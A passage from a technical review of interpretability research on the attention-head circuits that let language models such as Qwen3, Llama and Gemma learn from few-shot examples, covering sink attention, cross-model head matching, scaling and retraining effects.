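m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + c + e^S)

N is the number of labels, and n is the number whose class matches. L is the attention score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink, and c is the combined contribution of all other positions. Labels that don't match have a score of 0, so each adds 1 to the denominator.

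Suppose six of twelve labels match, L is 2, c is 4 and S is 4. The matching labels then receive 41% of the attention. If S falls to 1, their share rises to 78%, although the match is no better.

Heads in the early layers detect that a label has occurred before, and later heads carry this signal to the last arrow, where it lowers the sink's score. In Qwen3-4B, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels' score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. A random change of the same size moved this relative score by at most 0.2 nats. Adding the signal also made the readers somewhat better at distinguishing matching from non-matching labels.

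The formula also predicts attention on prompts it was not fitted to, but less accurately when they contain more examples. With constants fitted on twelve examples, it predicted the readers' attention on prompts with one label per class to within a median error of 7 percentage points in Qwen and 4 in Llama. On prompts with eighteen examples, the median errors rose to 15 and 13 points, and the predictions were nearly always too high. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each label gets less when there are more of them.

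### Are the named heads enough?

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads. Gao and Gao first named 67 of them and tested whether these could produce the answer alone by replacing the other heads' outputs at the last arrow with outputs from comparable prompts. With twelve more heads from later searches, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin. With another 110 heads, found using meaningful labels, it did better than the full model. On labels such as "foo" and "bar", its margin was 0.89 nats above the full model's 0.55.

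Their abstract's claim that the named heads alone reproduce the behaviour is too broad, because the replacement affects only the last arrow. The whole model still runs at every other position, including the labels. The test shows that the selected heads can read the labels and produce an answer, but not that they can also store the information at the label positions. A circuit that more than doubles the margin also leaves out something that lowers the margin in the full model, as some circuits in the MIB benchmark did.

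The results also depended heavily on the choice of replacement. When the researchers used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. An early version of their test accidentally took replacements from a copy of the same prompt with different labels. Correcting this changed one result from +0.49 to −0.28 nats relative to the full model.

### Agreement and disagreement with Gemma-2

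The route resembles the one in Gemma-2 2B. In both accounts, information about each input moves to its output, then from the outputs to the last position.

Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B also both have links between outputs. The heads that detect repeated labels attend from one label to earlier copies of it, which is an edge from y_i to y_j in the notation used for Gemma. In Gemma, these edges mainly carry information about the type of earlier outputs to later ones, whereas in Qwen3-4B they help establish that the prompt contains labels worth reading.

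The findings differ most clearly on the role of similarity. Swapping keys or queries between valid prompts had almost no effect in Gemma-2 2B, whereas Gao and Gao changed the answer by changing the readers' queries. As with the earlier classification studies, the difference in tasks can explain this, because only a classification prompt requires the model to choose between right and wrong labels.

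None of the three models is a Gemma model, so a shared algorithm is still unproven. The sufficiency test also keeps selected heads rather than selected routes between positions, so it doesn't show how well the parallel circuit would perform. The most direct comparison would run the same prompts on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B, using country-capital pairs to test the rule and labelled sentences to test the matching.

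### The same jobs in different heads

The details vary even among the three models that Gao and Gao studied. In this table, "Share carried by twenty readers" is the fraction of the effect of changing a sentence's class that they reproduced by patching those twenty readers. They measured it on prompts that used rare invented words as labels.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
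| Layers that contain the readers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share carried by twenty readers | 60% | All of it | 45% |
| Encoding of the new sentence's class | Two heads carry 40% | Spread over more heads | Spread over more heads |
| Route from the readers to the answer | Partly through late attention heads | Partly through late attention heads | No late attention heads needed |

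Llama is also much more likely than Qwen to answer with one of the labels when none of them repeats. With four examples, it did so 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

The researchers counted a link as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero and a control within noise. They did not require similar effect sizes, and the sizes differed by up to a factor of three. This standard is reasonable for claiming that the models share an algorithm, but too loose for claiming that they work the same way in detail.

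The same type of head can do different things in different models. In Llama, sixteen heads with high induction scores kept the reader heads' attention on the sink, so removing the sixteen raised the margin by about a nat. A head's induction score evidently doesn't determine what it contributes to few-shot learning.

Individual heads match only between closely related models. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 both have 36 layers, and their five strongest reader heads and five strongest brake heads have the same layer and head numbers. The 0.6B and 1.7B versions, which both have 28 layers, have their top two brake heads and nine reader heads in the same positions. Gao and Gao couldn't tell whether these matches came from the initial weights, the order of the training data or the task.

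The heads within a layer have no natural order, because rearranging them along with their weights doesn't change the output. The task might make the same layer important in two models, but neither the task nor the order of the training data gives a reason to prefer head 11 over head 12. So if the matches aren't a coincidence, the models probably started from related weights. There is likewise no reason to expect L14H0 in an unrelated model to do what it does in Gemma-2 2B, where it is the strongest function-vector head.

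*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) also makes head-level comparisons, in newer models that process both images and text, though on a rather different task. Each prompt shows two images with the same invented label, and the model has to choose which of two further images should get that label. One option repeats the pattern of the examples (small, large, small, for instance) with new shapes, while the other reuses their shapes but breaks the pattern.

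In Gemma-4 26B, patching individual heads had mostly negligible effects, but L28H12 stood out for supporting the pattern-based choice and L12H11 for supporting the shape-based choice. A few heads also dominated in Gemma-4 31B and in five further models from the Gemma-4, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. In each of those five models, the head that most strongly supported the pattern-based choice was in the second half of the network.

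The patch came from a prompt in which the two options were swapped, so the answer changed from "A" to "B". A head that only passes on the chosen letter would therefore have looked like one that recognises the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues also found that removing three of the heads from Gemma-4 26B or 31B hurt performance on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles more than removing three random heads, which is some further evidence that the heads matter for abstract patterns. But when they let Gemma-4 26B reason in words before answering, it chose the matching pattern 100% of the time even without those heads. A circuit for immediate answers may therefore explain little about how a model answers after writing out its reasoning.

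One could also look for matching heads in the weights, without running any prompts. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the directions in which one head writes with those from which a later head reads. Their score is

PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_m

where m is the dimension of each head and the θ_i are the angles between the two sets of directions. The score is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and m if they are identical. In GPT-2 small, m is 64 and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so two random sets would score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

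High scores linked previous-token heads to induction heads, the two types of head that together perform classical induction. Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied the method to BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using the Mary and John task to identify the heads. A high score shows that one head could pass information to another, but patching would still be needed to show that it does so in a few-shot prompt.

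### What changes with size?

Larger models are better at following examples whose labels contradict their usual meaning. Gao and Gao examined this in four sizes of Qwen3, using twelve examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", either in their ordinary roles or exchanged. They split the margins into two parts:

follows the examples = (ordinary margin + exchanged margin) / 2

follows word meaning = (ordinary margin − exchanged margin) / 2

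When the labels have their ordinary roles, both parts favour the right answer. When the labels are exchanged, they work against each other.

| Qwen3 model | Ordinary margin | Exchanged margin | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

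In the smallest model, the two parts cancel out almost exactly. Both grow with model size, but the part that follows the examples grows faster. This may be why swapped labels affect small models' answers without reliably reversing them.

The researchers found readers, brakes and the repeated-label signal at every size, so they attribute the change to the balance between these parts rather than to a new component. The combined effect of the heads that hold back word meaning rose along with the exchanged margin. But four models from one family are too few to establish that those heads cause the improvement, since many other things also change with size.

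### Does further training preserve a circuit?

Gao and Gao tested the 189 heads they had selected in the base version of Qwen3-4B, unchanged, in the version trained to follow instructions. With arbitrary labels, these heads alone again did at least as well as the full model. Removing them did about as much damage as removing every head at the last arrow. With meaningful labels, they kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples. Instruction training made both parts of the margin about two and a half times larger, so their ratio hardly changed.

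This is the best evidence that individual heads can keep the same function through further training. But it comes from a single model, and its two versions share an architecture and presumably have very similar weights.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the balance between the heads by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with either few or many examples. Removing the readers did about three times as much damage after this training as before, while removing the brakes had much the same effect in both versions. The researchers had expected training on many examples to strengthen the brakes, because favouring the most recent label hurts performance on those prompts, but it did not.

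More drastic retraining can change much more. Kong and colleagues compared two ordinary 7-billion-parameter models with versions retrained as masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several steps and can use the text on both sides. The pairs were Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each task, they measured the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring connections of the two models in a pair as

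J = s / (2,000 − s)

where s is the number of connections the two models share. The table converts their results back to s and gives the average layer of the high-scoring connections before and after retraining.

| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
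| Arithmetic puzzle | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves the computation on the first two tasks and reorganises it on the others. The change in depth supports this distinction better than the overlap does, because the Llama pair shares only 102 connections on the task about years, while the Qwen pair shares 367 on the task about missing phrases. The results show that retraining can move a computation to other layers, but not that it would do so to the circuit in Gemma-2, because none of the tasks is few-shot learning.

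The parts can also appear at different times during the original training. Gao and Gao tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, with 30 prompts at each stage. The earliest versions could already copy a repeated label. In the 1B model, the ability to hold back when no label repeated came later. The ability to choose labels by class had appeared in the 7B model by 630 billion training tokens, but the 1B model still lacked it after 4 trillion. Size alone probably doesn't explain this difference, because the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has working readers, although the two tests used different prompts.

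### Small transformers trained from scratch

The linear-regression experiment by Bakalova and colleagues may explain why links between examples help. Transformers with 4 to 12 layers had to infer a hidden vector v from inputs x and outputs y = v · x, and blocking the links hurt the shallow ones most.

A transformer can solve this problem approximately by imitating gradient descent. Starting from a guess of zero for v, one step gives the estimate

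v̂ = η (y_1 x_1 + y_2 x_2 + … + y_N x_N)

where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input is v̂ · x_(N+1). Each example contributes a separate term, so the parallel circuit is enough for this step.

But the estimate is distorted when the inputs overlap. Suppose v is (2, 1) and the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with outputs 2 and 3. The sum is then (5, 3). For the new inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model would predict 5η and 3η, but the right answers are 2 and 1, and no step size η gives both.

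Further steps can correct the error, but a transformer needs more layers to carry them out. Alternatively, the model can first pass information between the inputs to account for their overlap. Bakalova and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such preprocessing makes the method converge faster. This fits their finding that shallow models, which can carry out only a few steps, depend most on the links between inputs.

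The explanation probably doesn't carry over to Gemma. In the regression formula, each example's influence depends on how similar its input is to the new one, but this similarity made no difference in the swaps on Gemma-2 2B. On Capitalization, even the 27B model needs the links despite its depth. Links between examples can be useful in all of these experiments, but apparently for different reasons.

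Gao and Gao also trained small transformers, with four layers and 3.4 million parameters, from scratch on an artificial version of their classification task. These models learned to store information at the labels and read it at the last position. One or two reader heads were enough, whereas Qwen3-4B uses about ninety. Gao and Gao suggest that large models need so many because no single head can change the logits enough.

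The signal for repeated labels, however, did not form in the first two versions of the experiment, in which reading the labels always gave the right answer. In a third version, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five training runs learned this task, and the signal appeared in all four. The small models developed the signal only when the labels were sometimes unreliable. Differences in training text might therefore be one reason why Llama uses unrepeated labels much more readily than Qwen, though nobody has tested this in full-sized models.
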